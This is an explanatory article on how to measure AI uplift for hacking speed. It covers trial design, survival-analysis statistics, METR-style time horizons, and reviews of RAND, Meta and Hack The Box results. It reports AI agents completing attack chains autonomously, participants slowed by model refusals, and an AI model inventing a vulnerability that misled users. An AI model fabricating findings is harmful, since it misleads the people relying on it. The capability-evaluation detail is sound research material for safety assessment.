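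Researchers usually choose the targets in hacking trials, so participants can't hold back the ones that suit AI, but they can still decline to join. Security professionals who now work through AI agents all day have little reason to volunteer for a trial that may randomly assign them to work without AI, yet their speed-up is the most important to measure. Assigning each person to one arm for the whole study makes this worse, because the control group gets no AI at all. METR listed that design among its options, along with shorter and more intensive experiments, higher pay and fixed tasks.

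### A speed-up without a finish line

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published on 30 November, gives all participants the same task and randomly assigns each of them one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Nobody has to work without AI, which removes the main reason for refusing to take part, but it also means the trial can't measure the benefit of AI over no AI.

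Participants had eight hours of active human time to speed up a fine-tuning script, a program that further trains an existing AI model. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, which gives the speed-up of 1.8 (8 divided by 4.4). The figure is provisional because METR published it as a research note, a format it describes as unpolished and less thoroughly reviewed than its other research.

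Unlike a capture-the-flag trial, METR's pilot has no fixed objective, and everyone has a level of performance at every moment. The finish line is whatever level the Opus 4.6 arm reached by hour 8. If P_F(t) and P_O(t) stand for the two arms' performance after t hours, the calculation finds the time t* at which

P_F(t*) = P_O(8),

and the speed-up is 8/t*. Someone who would have kept improving after hour 8 causes no censoring problem, because the comparison doesn't use anything later. But the finish line is itself an estimate from a limited number of people, and its error carries over into the speed-up.

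The result also depends on how quickly people are still improving at the end, because a small gain in quality saves more time when progress has nearly stopped. Suppose that people with the older model have cut the running time of a script by 38% at hour 4 and by 40% at hour 8, and that people with the newer model are always two percentage points ahead. People with the newer model reach 40% at hour 4, so the speed-up is 2. If people with the older model instead improve steadily by five points an hour, they still reach 40% at hour 8, but the same two-point lead gives a speed-up of only 1.05.

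METR's figure of 1.8 measures human labour. If Fable 5 ran for longer between instructions than Opus 4.6, elapsed time would have fallen by less than active human time, and could have risen. The task was also AI research, where a partly improved script has some value, whereas on most hacking targets an attacker gains nothing until a step works.

The method could still suit hacking trials in which few people finish, if researchers count the steps completed. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* plots the average number of steps completed against tokens used for agents attempting a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. In a trial with people, researchers could measure how long the AI arm takes to reach the average number of steps the control arm completed by the session limit. Steps differ in difficulty, so the result would partly depend on where the hard steps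 come in the attack.

### Time horizons measure difficulty

AISI and Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, both publish "time horizons" for hacking. A time horizon is the length of task that an AI model completes with a given probability, where length means the time a human expert needs. Time horizons are given in hours or minutes, so readers easily mistake them for measures of the AI's speed. AI models are usually much faster than people at the tasks they solve. Both organisations use METR's method or one very like it, and METR (2026) warned in January that a time horizon is not how long an AI can work independently.

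The calculation makes the difference clear. Researchers give each task a human time t, run the model on it several times and count the successes. As METR (2026) explains, they then fit a curve, which one can write as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here h is the 50% time horizon, and β determines how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The model's own running time doesn't appear in the formula, so an agent that solves a three-hour task in ten minutes gets the same credit as one that takes all night.

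The horizon also depends on the chosen success rate. If h is the 50% horizon, the 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). When β is 1, a 50% horizon of three hours becomes an 80% horizon of 45 minutes. AISI uses 80% and Lyptus uses 50%, which makes their figures look further apart than they are. The Lyptus figures below come from The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

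| | AISI | Lyptus Research |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 80% | 50% |
| Token limit per task | 2.5 million | 2 million |
| Example | 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5 | About 3 hours for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex |
| Doubling time | 4.7 months since late 2024 | 5.7 months since 2024 |
| Human times | Timed experts for over a third of tasks, experts' estimates for the rest | Testing with ten security professionals, 291 tasks in all |

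AISI made its 4.7-month estimate in February 2026, after estimating eight months in November 2025. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, substantially exceeded the trend. Mythos Preview succeeded in every attempt at the six tasks that AISI rates at eight hours or more. The longest task in the set is 12 hours, so these results can't show how far beyond that the model's horizon extends. Neither set of figures includes Fable 5.

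A horizon that doubles every five months doesn't mean that attacks take half as long every five months. A longer horizon can even come with a longer running time. When Lyptus raised the token limit for GPT-5.3 Codex from two million to ten million, the same model could do up to five times as much work on each task, and its horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours.

The human times are rough too. For METR's own tasks, mostly in software and research, about 80% of individual timings fall within a factor of three of the task's true length, and about 80% of estimates made without timing fall within a factor of four. A three-hour task could easily be timed at one hour or nine. AISI has only a few human timings for its six longest tasks, and its newest results depend most on those tasks.

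METR also calculates task lengths by averaging only the times of people who finished, because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty. METR acknowledges that survival analysis would produce longer estimates. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) estimated that counting failed attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%.

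Random error in the human times probably has the opposite effect. The tasks that look longest are disproportionately those whose lengths METR overestimated, so models that solve them get too much credit. METR estimates that correcting for this could lower the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though anything from no reduction to 60% is plausible. The trend is more robust than the individual horizons. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, every variation changed the doubling time by less than 10%, although there wasn't enough data to test whether METR had used more skilled people on the harder tasks.

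Converting a horizon into a speed-up would require the records that METR's developers struggled to keep. According to METR, researchers would have to measure, for tasks of each length, how long a person spends prompting the model, waiting for it, checking its output and doing the remaining work by hand. Screen recordings could provide those times.

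## How long should sessions be, and how many participants are needed?

The precision of a timed comparison depends mainly on how many participants succeed rather than how many take part, because AI's effect shows in how the successes split between the arms. With arms of equal size, about half of the successes should come from each arm if AI makes no difference. If AI doubles the hazard, about two in three of the early successes should come from the AI arm. A participant who runs out of time stays in the comparison but adds no success.

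### Schoenfeld's formula

Power is the chance that a trial detects an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Researchers planning a timed trial usually choose the power they want, then work out how many successes they need with a formula named after the statistician David Schoenfeld. For arms of equal size it is

successes = 4(z_a + z_b)² / (ln HR)²,

where HR is the hazard ratio the trial should be able to detect. The value of z_a is 1.96 for the usual 5% significance level, and z_b is 0.84 for 80% power. The formula follows from the standard error of ln HR, which is about 2/√D after D successes. To give 80% power, the true ln HR has to lie 1.96 + 0.84, or 2.8, standard errors from zero. Solving for D gives the formula.

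Detecting a hazard ratio of 3 requires about 26 successes, a ratio of 2 about 66, and a ratio of 1.4 about 277. Smaller effects require many more successes because halving the natural log of the hazard ratio quadruples the number needed.

*Empirical Comparison of Win Ratio and Joint Frailty Models* gives the general formula for unequal arms, which replaces the 4 with 1/(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of participants in one arm. Putting two-thirds of the participants in the AI arm raises the number of successes needed for a hazard ratio of 2 from 66 to 74. This increase may be acceptable if people are reluctant to work without AI.

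The number of participants needed is the number of successes needed divided by the share of participants expected to succeed. *Association of antiretroviral regimen changes and tuberculosis preventive therapy with all-cause mortality*, a study of HIV patients in Ethiopia, used the same calculation with deaths in place of successes. The study was designed to detect a hazard ratio of 2.28, which requires about 46 deaths. About 15% of patients were expected to die, so it needed 302 patients.

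Simulations also show that power depends on the number of events. *Statistical Inference Methods for Two Crossing Survival Curves* kept 20 people in each arm and varied how many had censored times. The log-rank test, the standard test of whether two survival curves differ, had 78% power with no censoring, 67% with 20% censored and under 40% with 60% censored. Schoenfeld's formula, set to match the 78% figure, predicts about 69% power with 20% censored and 41% with 60% censored.

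The formula assumes a constant hazard ratio. If that is in doubt, researchers can use a joint test that can also detect effects that change over time, but *An approach to trial design and analysis* finds that it needs about 20% more events, or roughly 79 successes instead of 66. AI might also enable some people to succeed who otherwise never would. *Statistical design and analysis of controlled human malaria infection trials* simulated a similar situation, in which a treatment delays infection in some volunteers and prevents it in others. With 28 volunteers, the log-rank test was the most powerful when the treatment only delayed infection. A test that modelled both effects did better when both were present, but it depended heavily on the assumed distribution of times.

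### When timing saves participants

Timing is often recommended as a way to run smaller trials, but whether it allows them depends on how many participants succeed. The table compares a timed analysis with a count of successes, assuming a constant hazard ratio of 2 and 80% power.

| Success rate, control arm | Success rate, AI arm | People needed, timed analysis | People needed, success count |
|---|---|---|---|
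| 5% | 10% | 886 | 944 |
| 20% | 36% | 233 | 240 |
| 50% | 75% | 105 | 110 |
| 80% | 96% | 74 | 122 |
| 90% | 99% | 69 | 194 |

In the second row, 28% of all participants succeed on average, so 65.3 successes (the figure before rounding up to 66) require 65.3 / 0.28 = 233 participants. Both methods are approximations, so the small differences in the first three rows mean little.

When few participants succeed, nearly everyone is still working at the time of each success, so a success at minute 30 counts the same as one at minute 300, and only the total in each arm matters. When most participants succeed, the totals are near their maximum and can't differ much between arms, but the order of finishing still distinguishes the arms.

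Counting successes earlier in the session would recover part of this loss. A study that counts them when about 60% of the control arm has succeeded needs about 102 people. But researchers have to choose the time of the count in advance, and they seldom know when the control arm will reach 60%.

Tuberculosis researchers have moved towards timing for this reason. Their early-stage trials often measure how long it takes before a patient's samples no longer grow the bacteria. Standard treatment achieves this in most patients, so comparing the proportions of patients who reach that point requires large samples, as Weir and Wasserman (2021) explain in *Treatment effect measures for culture conversion endpoints*. Of the 11 registered trials they reviewed, seven used time as a primary outcome and one used a proportion.

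Most uplift studies are small for either purpose. *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) discusses 16 studies, which had a median of 110 participants. With 110 participants and a 28% success rate, a timed analysis has 80% power only for hazard ratios of about 2.7 or more. If 88% succeed, that threshold falls to about 1.8.

### A trial with nine successes

In the 2025 wet-lab biology trial, success was much rarer than planned. Hong and colleagues expected 18.8% of the control arm and 40.4% of the AI arm to complete the core sequence of three tasks. At those rates, about 75 people per arm would have given 90% power. Experts and experienced forecasters were less optimistic, predicting 12% and 27%. The actual rates among the 153 participants were 6.6% without AI and 5.2% with it.

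The largest gap between planned and observed success rates was in molecular cloning, where the planned rate without AI was 58.5% and only 18% of participants succeeded. With nine successes in total, a timed analysis would have 80% power only for a hazard ratio of about 6.5. At the observed success rates, reaching 66 successes would have required about 1,100 people.

Measuring time did not help the main comparison. The restricted mean times over 53 days differed by 0.11 days between the arms, because nearly every participant in both was counted as taking the full 53 days. For individual tasks, how much timing helped depended on how common success was. The AI arm had the higher success rate in these four tasks, shown with one-sided P values.

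| Task | Success, control arm | Success, AI arm | P, success count | P, log-rank test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 78% | 82% | 0.33 | 0.016 |
| Cell culture | 55% | 69% | 0.059 | 0.012 |
| Virus production | 12% | 18% | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| RNA measurement | 7% | 10% | 0.29 | 0.18 |

Part of each drop comes from the choice of test, because Hong and colleagues used Fisher's exact test for the counts, which is conservative with small numbers. An ordinary test of two proportions on the same counts gives p-values of about 0.26, 0.04, 0.14 and 0.20. By that comparison, timing added almost nothing on the two rare tasks but a great deal on pipetting.

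In the pipetting task, half of the AI arm had passed by about day 2 and half of the control arm by about day 3. The log-rank test detected this early lead, but the difference in restricted mean time was not significant (P = 0.36, two-sided), because each person who never passed counted as the full 53 days, which outweighed a one-day lead.

### What intermediate steps can add

The trial also had a planned milestone for each task, such as keeping cells alive through one round of growth instead of three. Most of these milestones came late in the task, so they did little to distinguish people who had made good progress from those who had barely begun. In virus production, only ten people in each arm reached the milestone.

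Hong and colleagues therefore divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, counting the start of each task as its first step. For each task, they estimated how much AI raised the odds of getting further along. The estimated probability that AI helped at all ranged from 81% to 96% across the tasks. This is evidence that AI helped novices start tasks and make progress, which the completion counts don't show. Novices with AI led at 21 of the 22 steps, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds because the steps are not independent. Anyone who reached the fifth step of a task had also passed the first four, so an early lead tends to carry through to the later steps.

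Timing each step would add information about the steps that many participants reach. In the cell-culture task, 107 people reached the milestone, enough for 80% power to detect a hazard ratio of about 1.7. But speed at an early step may not carry over to the objective. In the cloning task, the AI arm first requested materials sooner than the control arm, but the two arms requested the correct materials at similar rates. Timing only the first request would have shown an improvement that didn't help anyone clone DNA. Weir and Wasserman describe a more serious example from tuberculosis. Some four-month treatments cleared bacteria from patients' samples sooner, but that didn't predict whether the shorter treatments would succeed.

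In a hacking trial, useful milestones would be steps that every route to the objective requires and that a program can check, such as gaining control of the first machine. Researchers should time each milestone from the start of the session, because timing the second from completion of the first would again compare only the participants who finished the first. If almost nobody reaches the objective, milestones can't show that AI helps people reach it.

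### Choosing the session limit

A longer session produces more successes per person, so the trial needs fewer people. The next table continues the example in which 20% of the control arm succeeds within eight hours and the hazard is constant. In this example, AI doubles the hazard, and people stop working when they succeed.

| Session limit | Share of all participants who succeed | People needed | Total hours worked |
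|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 8% | 818 | 1,570 |
| 4 hours | 15% | 428 | 1,580 |
| 8 hours | 28% | 233 | 1,590 |
| 24 hours | 61% | 107 | 1,640 |
| 80 hours | 94% | 69 | 1,730 |

The total number of hours hardly changes, because with a constant hazard every hour is about equally likely to produce a success. At $150 an hour, each of these trials would cost around $240,000 in pay. The choice then depends mostly on whether it is harder to recruit more people or to get more hours from each. Long sessions suit a trial of scarce professionals, while a trial that can recruit hundreds of students for an afternoon is better off with short ones.

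If the hazard isn't constant, some time limits are better than others. On a target that takes three hours of preparation, a two-hour session would produce no successes. Short sessions also miss slow successes and any help that AI gives with the later steps. In a group of mixed ability, by contrast, most of the able participants may finish early, so the later hours cost as much as the first ones but produce fewer successes.

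In long sessions, people also tire and more of them leave, which can bias the curve. Paskov and colleagues add that longer studies give AI developers more time to change the model and give control participants more chances to use AI secretly or pick up ideas from people who have it. During the eight weeks of the biology trial, two new models came out and the AI arm received both, so the trial measured the effect of a changing set of models rather than of any single one.

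Researchers can estimate what a shorter session would have found by reading a long session's survival curve at an earlier hour, but they cannot use a short session to learn what would have happened after it ended. The estimate is rough because people who know they have eight hours may pace themselves differently from people who have one.

In a study of speed, a sensible time limit would let well over half of the control arm succeed. Choosing that limit requires a pilot with people who resemble the real participants. Hong and colleagues recommend larger pilots for this reason, or longer studies. A team could also set a target for total successes across both arms, instead of a number of participants, and keep recruiting until they reach it. This protects the trial's power if the team misjudges the difficulty, as long as nobody looks at which arm the successes come from.

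Sperisen and colleagues found that an agent could solve, in under an hour, challenges that nearly everyone had failed to solve in eight hours. If everyone with such an agent succeeds and nobody without it does, five people in each arm are enough to show a significant difference in success rates (P = 0.008), and session length hardly matters. Measuring time becomes useful again when both arms have an agent and the study tests which agent is faster or how much a skilled user adds.

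### Several tasks for each person

Skill varies so much between people that, in a trial with one task per person, a few fast participants can look like an effect of AI. Researchers can reduce this problem by giving each person some tasks with AI and some without. If everyone finishes, and the logarithms of a person's two times have a correlation of 0.5, then 25 people who each do one task in both conditions give the same precision as 100 people who do one task each. METR notes that assigning each developer to one condition throughout gives less statistical power.

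Adding tasks does not fully substitute for adding people, because AI may help some people much more than others. A study of five people doing 100 tasks shows only how AI affects those five. The analysis also has to account for which sessions belong to the same person, for example with frailty terms.

The same person can't usefully attack the same target twice, so the tasks have to differ. IARPA (2025), a US intelligence research agency, describes a hacking experiment in which 34 people each did two one-hour sessions on a simulated network. The experiment tested a psychological trick against attackers, which was used in only one of the sessions. The researchers changed the details of the mission between sessions to limit learning. One mission may then be easier than the other, so each target should appear equally often with and without AI, and equally often first and second.

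Balancing the order cancels ordinary practice effects, such as everyone being 10% faster the second time, but not carry-over effects that depend on which condition came first. For example, a task might take 60 minutes without AI and 30 with it, but people who start with AI might learn a technique that cuts their next unaided session to 40 minutes. The unaided average across both orders would then be 50 minutes, and the time ratio would be 1.7 instead of 2. Comparing only the first sessions avoids this bias, but it discards half the data and the design's main advantage, which is comparing each person with themselves.

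Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) used both designs in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, where the longest tasks allowed 13 hours. Ten people without a science background alternated between conditions over many short tasks, while 47 people with programming experience mostly did one long task in one condition. Using both designs makes sense for hacking too. Novices learn a lot from their first target, so carry-over could be severe, and a long attack may leave no time for another. Professionals have less to learn from each session and are harder to recruit, which makes repeated tasks more attractive. But strict alternation lets participants predict their next condition, so random order is safer if they have any choice of task.

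### Pay

How participants are paid affects how fast they work and when they quit. METR's first developer study, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), paid developers by the hour. It avoided a bonus for each completed task because developers might split their work into smaller pieces or lower their standards to finish sooner.

Lower standards matter less in capture-the-flag trials, where a program rejects wrong answers, and quitting is the larger risk. GrammaTech's *Cyber Security Study Stage 3 Released* describes a study that paid $5 to $75 for each completed objective, each expected to take 30 to 60 minutes. Under this scheme, someone stuck on a hard objective loses money by staying with it. If AI makes success look more likely, people in the AI arm will persist longer, and the trial will partly measure the effect of pay. This may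 be realistic, since criminals are also paid for results, but researchers then have to count quitting as part of the outcome.

Paying participants for success also gives those in the control arm a reason to use AI secretly. Zhang and colleagues point out that most participants in their written tasks earned an hourly wage with no reward for performance, so they had little to gain from cheating.

If hourly pay stops when a participant succeeds, the fastest attackers earn the least. Paying everyone for the whole session, including those who finish early, removes the reward for delay and the penalty for being stuck. A modest bonus for success can keep people trying, as long as the terms are the same in both arms. A bonus for speed is harder to justify unless the trial is about attackers racing a deadline.

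### What to fix in advance

In a timed trial, the choice of summary number can change the conclusion. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) reanalysed METR's first developer study and found that the same 246 tasks support a slowdown of 19% or 24%, depending on how they are averaged. The choice of average can even change whether AI appears to slow people down or speed them up. In Lijo's invented example, AI makes the typical task take 10.5% longer but cuts total working time by 10.4%, because it saves time on the longest tasks.

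A plan also has to be specific enough that two analysts would get the same number from the same logs. For a trial with one target and one session per person, it might contain these entries.

| Choice | Example of an exact entry |
|---|---|
| Clock | Elapsed minutes from when the target goes live, paused only for platform failures |
| Event | First submission that the checker accepts |
| Limit | 480 minutes, with no extensions |
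| Summary number | Difference in restricted mean time up to 480 minutes |
| Quitters | Counted as 480 minutes without success, with bounds as a check |
| Size | Recruitment stops at 66 successes across both arms |

The entry for participants who quit has to cover every analysis. Hong and colleagues treated these participants as failures when analyzing success counts but censored them when analyzing times. Both rules were in the plan, but the two analyses address different questions. This difference may explain part of the gap between the P values for counts and for times.

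Researchers sometimes have to change a trial's plan. After the biology trial ended, Hong and colleagues lowered the amount of virus that counted as success to a fifth of the original threshold, because the small volumes of DNA they had supplied made that threshold unrealistic. They made the change before they knew which participants had used AI, and they published it. The same precautions would apply in a hacking trial if a target turned out to have a broken step or an unintended shortcut.

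## What have studies of AI assistance found about hacking speed?

Experiments with the chatbots of 2024 and 2025 found few statistically significant gains in hacking speed. Agents released since then need less than an hour to finish targets that almost nobody using a chatbot could finish in eight hours. These results are hard to compare because the chatbot experiments tested people with and without AI, while most of the newer results compare one AI system with another, or with people who attacked under different conditions.

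### Trials with chatbots

In an early experiment at Meta, which develops the Llama models, 62 volunteers from the company attacked two different practice targets of similar difficulty (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, *CYBERSECEVAL 3*, 2024). The volunteers included novices and experts. They had the internet but no AI for the first target, and for the second they also had Llama 3 405B as a chatbot. The researchers divided each attack into phases and found no significant difference in how many phases people completed. No novice completed all of them. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes the uplift as insignificant for both novices and experts.

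Everyone in this experiment worked without AI first and with it second, so the effect of AI cannot be separated from the effects of practice, tiredness and the change of target. If the second target needed 25% more time, an AI that cut times by a fifth would appear to have no effect. Practice would make a useless AI look helpful. Wan and colleagues also set out to measure speed, but they had times only for the phases that somebody finished. They warn that success varied so much between people that the study could detect only large effects. The result is evidence against a dramatic benefit from one model in mid-2024, but it does not rule out a smaller one.

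RAND's trial for AISI avoided order effects by randomly assigning each participant to work either with or without AI. It ran from September 2025 to January 2026 with 157 people, about half of whom had AI. The models included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. AISI wanted to know about attackers below expert level, so RAND recruited novices and a group it calls technical participants, some of whom had a cybersecurity background. They worked on three attack chains, each a complete attack divided into a series of questions. The chains covered network operations, breaking into operating systems, and finding and exploiting flaws.

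Nearly everyone failed the harder chains, with or without AI. What Aguirre and colleagues learned about speed therefore comes mostly from the easiest one.

| | Novices | Technical participants |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in success rate with AI, easiest chain | 18 percentage points | 5 percentage points |
| Time ratio, finishers only | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| Statistically significant time ratio? | No | No |

The time ratios weren't significant at the usual level, so their 95% intervals include 1. Intervals for ratios are usually symmetric on a logarithmic scale, so if the novices' interval is centred on 2.2 and reaches down to 1, it must also reach up to at least 2.2², or 4.8. The trial is therefore compatible with AI having no effect on novices' speed and also with AI making them almost five times as fast. For the technical participants, the upper end of the interval is at least 2.0.

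Aguirre and colleagues cautiously suggest that AI may help novices more. The times are very weak evidence for this. Because neither ratio was significant, the difference between 2.2 and 1.4 can be no more than about one standard error, and a difference of that size would often turn up even if AI sped up both groups equally. The success rates are not much stronger evidence. If half of the 157 participants were novices, with about 39 of them in each arm, the 13-point difference between the two groups' gains would have a standard error of up to 16 points.

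The study could also have missed a larger effect. With 78 novices, half of whom succeeded, a survival analysis would have 80% power only for a hazard ratio of about 2.5 or more.

### What the finishers' times can support

Aguirre and colleagues' summary gives time ratios only for people who completed a challenge, and mentions no survival analysis or other adjustment for those who ran out of time. As explained earlier, people who finish only because of AI can distort such ratios in either direction. The risk is greater for the novices' ratio than for the technical participants' ratio, because AI increased the number of finishers more among novices.

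It is possible to work out how much of the 2.2 this could explain. Assume that AI never stopped anyone who would have finished without it, and that the ratio compares average times. Let p be the share of novices in the control arm who finished. In the AI arm the share was p + 0.18, so the always-finishers, meaning people who would have finished in either arm, made up p/(p + 0.18) of those who finished with AI. The worst case for a real speed-up is that everyone else finished instantly and dragged the average down. Even then, the time ratio for the always-finishers would be at least

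2.2 × p/(p + 0.18).

If 30% of the control arm finished, the worst-case speed-up is 1.4, so some of the effect would remain. If only 15% finished, it is 1.0, and the extra finishers could account for the whole difference. For the technical participants, that threshold is 12.5%. RAND's summary gives the gains in success but not the baseline rates, so readers can't tell whether the trial was above or below the threshold. The calculation also treats 2.2 as exact, though it is far from exact.

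Among novices who finished, those with AI took less than half as long as those without it. Estimating the effect of AI requires a measure that also includes people who didn't finish, such as the restricted mean time over the eight hours. RAND could calculate this from the success times, any early departures and the number of people who ran out of time.

### Where AI saves time and where it costs time

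A single ratio for a whole attack also doesn't show how much time each stage took. In the RAND trial, AI helped novices most at the start of an attack.

*Decompiling the Synergy*, a study of reverse engineering by Basque, Doria and colleagues, shows a similar unevenness in finer detail. Reverse engineering means working out what a program does from its compiled form, without the source code, and attackers use it to find flaws. The study's 24 novices and 24 experts each worked on two programs, with AI available for only one of them, chosen at random. The researchers presented the work at NDSS, a security conference, in February 2026, but the participants used older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

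Participants wrote an explanation of how someone could read the flag, but didn't have to break into anything. Two researchers scored each explanation from 0 to 8. The clock ran from when a participant clicked "Start" until they clicked "Finish", and sessions had no time limit.

But these times show when people stopped working, whether or not they had solved the puzzle, so someone who gave up early looks fast. The researchers had expected a novice to need up to two hours for each program. The novices stopped after about 70 minutes on average and scored only 3.1 points, so many of them had evidently given up or settled for a partial answer.

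Basque and colleagues deal with this by dividing the score by the minutes spent. With AI, the novices' average rate rose from 0.04 to 0.07 points per minute, a gain of 98% before rounding (P = 0.03), and no longer differed significantly from the experts' rate. The experts' own rate didn't change significantly. (The paper elsewhere gives 0.06 as the novices' rate without AI, but that seems to be an average over both conditions, since the scores printed beside it match the overall averages.)

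Points per minute measures efficiency, and it can double without anyone finishing sooner. The novices might have understood the same amount in half the time, or twice as much in the same time. Across whole sessions, the researchers found no sign that AI changed how long people spent viewing functions, the named units that make up a program, which suggests that at least part of the gain was in understanding. The measure can also favour people who leave early. Someone who earns two easy points in ten minutes and then leaves has a rate of 0.20, while someone who solves the entire problem in an hour has a rate of 0.13.

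Novices also did not benefit evenly. Basque and colleagues ranked all participants by their rate with AI. The top ten, whose rates averaged 0.17, included five novices, and the bottom ten, whose rates averaged 0.02, included nine. If the five novices in the top ten were typical of that group, they contributed about half of the total for all 24 novices, so the novice average is a poor measure of how AI affected an ordinary novice.

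AI made little difference to the experts' average speed, but it had large effects in both directions on individual functions. On four functions that implement well-known algorithms, experts with AI were more than twice as fast as experts without it. On two functions with custom code, experts with AI took at least three times as long, and they returned to one of these functions up to 14 times more often. They spent the hours they saved on standard code on the unusual parts. This pattern would mean that AI speeds up attacks that consist mostly of standard steps, but it could delay an attack that depends on a single unfamiliar piece of code.

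Three participants also reported a vulnerability that the AI model had made up, and each had spent at least 231% more time than average on the function that supposedly contained it.

Aguirre and colleagues say that refusals by the models also made participants less efficient. The time ratios of 2.2 and 1.4 are for models with safeguards in place, and the same models might have saved more time without them.

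How much time people lose to a refusal may depend on who is asking. Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, followed 41 people who used an AI assistant during a 24-hour capture-the-flag contest at a university. Several said refusals were the most frustrating part of working with it, and others complained of losing time to faulty reasoning and code that didn't run. Agents working on the same challenges didn't have these problems. Tang and colleagues think some participants may have misunderstood what had gone wrong, and found that poor prompts often held people back more than the model's limits did. The contest had no control arm, so it can't show whether these people would have been faster on their own.

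### Competition times

Contests supply far more data than trials, and some of the most quoted speed figures come from them. In November 2025, the training company Hack The Box ran NeuroGrid, a 72-hour contest with 36 challenges. *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025*, the company's report on the contest, compares 120 teams that used AI agents under human supervision with 958 human-only teams, counting every team that attempted at least one challenge.

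| Teams compared | Solve rate, AI teams ÷ human-only teams | Speed, AI teams ÷ human-only teams |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3.2 | 1.4 |
| Top 10% | 2.3 | 2.9 |
| Top 5% | 1.7 | 4.1 |

The report calls this a controlled comparison, but the teams chose whether to compete with AI. People who can set up agents for a security contest may be better hackers to begin with, or more determined. More than half of the human-only teams solved nothing, which suggests that many entered casually. Any human-only team could also have secretly used a chatbot, which would make AI look less useful than it was.

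Hack The Box's speed figures compare median solve times among only the teams that solved each challenge, according to the report's method note. The company's press release presented them as output within the set period, with "up to 4.1x more output" for elite teams and 1.4 times for all teams. Output over the 72 hours would be the number of challenges solved, and by that measure the top AI teams' advantage was 1.7 times. The best human-only team solved all 36 challenges, and the best AI team solved 32.

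Looking only at elite teams adds further selection, because a team's rank depends on how it did in the contest. If Hack The Box ranked the two groups separately, its top 5% contains 48 human-only teams and six AI teams. The quick times of six AI teams chosen afterwards for performing best are weak evidence of how AI would affect any given skilled team.

It is unclear whether AI teams were faster or slower overall. In the report, AI teams were 43% faster across all teams that solved challenges, but Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* describes them as marginally slower on average. Both could be true if one figure is a median and the other a mean, since a few very slow solves raise the mean without changing the median. According to the press release, lower-performing AI teams were 12.5% slower, often because they got stuck in unproductive loops.

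Hack The Box also doesn't define when the clock for a challenge starts, which could change the result because 36 challenges were open at once. For example, a human team might solve five challenges one after another, taking two hours for each, while an AI team's agents work on all five at the same time and take four hours for each. The AI team takes twice as long per challenge if the clock starts when a team opens the challenge, but it has the shorter median time, four hours against six, if the clock starts when the contest does.

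The company also has a commercial interest in the conclusions, because it sells cybersecurity training and the report urges employers to invest in training people to work with AI. That is a reason to trust the method note over the headline, though it doesn't make the solve times wrong.

Hack The Box's *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team* covers three years of a different contest, for company security teams. It explicitly measures solve times from the start of the event. The median recorded solve came after 1,564 minutes in 2024, 978 in 2025 and 827 in 2026. The number of teams that solved everything rose from two to three and then to 15.

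Hack The Box calls AI a leading accelerator, but four-fifths of the 12-hour fall had already happened by 2025. The company also acknowledges that it can't isolate a single cause, because the challenges, the competitors and the available tools all changed. In 2026, accounts registered as agents submitted only 4.2% of the flags, which is a minimum for AI's share of the work because people can also use AI from their own accounts. Seventeen of the top 25 teams had an agent account, which might mean that agents help teams win or that strong teams are quicker to try new tools.

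### Agents on the same targets

In most of these studies, a person decided what to do next and AI answered questions or carried out parts of the job. Results are very different when an agent makes those decisions. Tang and colleagues ran 12 combinations of agent software and Claude models on the 17 challenges in their contest. The best combination cost $96.32 to run and scored 4,900 of the 7,700 available points, which would have put it second among the human teams. It needed about a fifth as much cumulative runtime as the humans. People eat and sleep during a 24-hour contest, so the agent was probably less than five times as fast as a person actively working.

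RAND's rerun is more informative because it used the same challenges as the trial. Sperisen and colleagues gave them to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running the Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 models. The successful runs each took under an hour and together cost less than $20 in model usage. The prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge, and a person stepped in only occasionally, when a process had hung.

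In the original trial, people who worked on a challenge for the full session without solving it had a time-to-compromise of more than eight hours, while the agent's was less than one hour. The agent was therefore more than eight times as fast as each of them, including those who had a chatbot. This is only a minimum because their times are censored, and some of them would never have succeeded.

This isn't an estimate of uplift. RAND changed the models and moved from a chatbot to an agent at the same time, so the rerun can't separate the effects of the two changes. The operators were also researchers who knew the challenges, although they kept that knowledge out of the prompts. Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone able to install Claude Code could now do the same. That is plausible given how little guidance the agent needed, but they didn't test novices. They note that some non-technical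 people may still find the installation daunting, and timing that starts once the agent is running excludes that step.

One model also came across progress that a different model had made on a target and built on it, which saved time and money. The time recorded for such a run leaves out the work already done. Sperisen and colleagues point out that attackers may find the same shortcut on real systems if the owners don't fully clean up after a break-in. In a timed trial, the organisers should restore the target before every run unless they mean to study this effect.

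Despite these limits, the rerun makes the 2025 estimates a poor guide to how AI now affects attack times. The ratios of 2.2 and 1.4 reflect what people could do with advice from a chatbot. Once an agent does nearly all the work, everyone's time approaches the agent's running time, and differences in the time ratio come mainly from how long people would have needed without it. Suppose an agent needs 45 minutes whoever starts it, while a novice would need 20 hours unaided and a technical person would need five. The time ratios are then 27 and 6.7, although both people take the same time with the agent and neither contributes anything.

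The estimates for chatbots also can't simply be scaled up to agents. A chatbot's benefit depended on how well the person could follow its advice, so a better chatbot might have raised the ratios gradually. An agent that completes the hack itself doesn't depend on the person in this way, at least on targets as simple as these.

### A range that two models always solve

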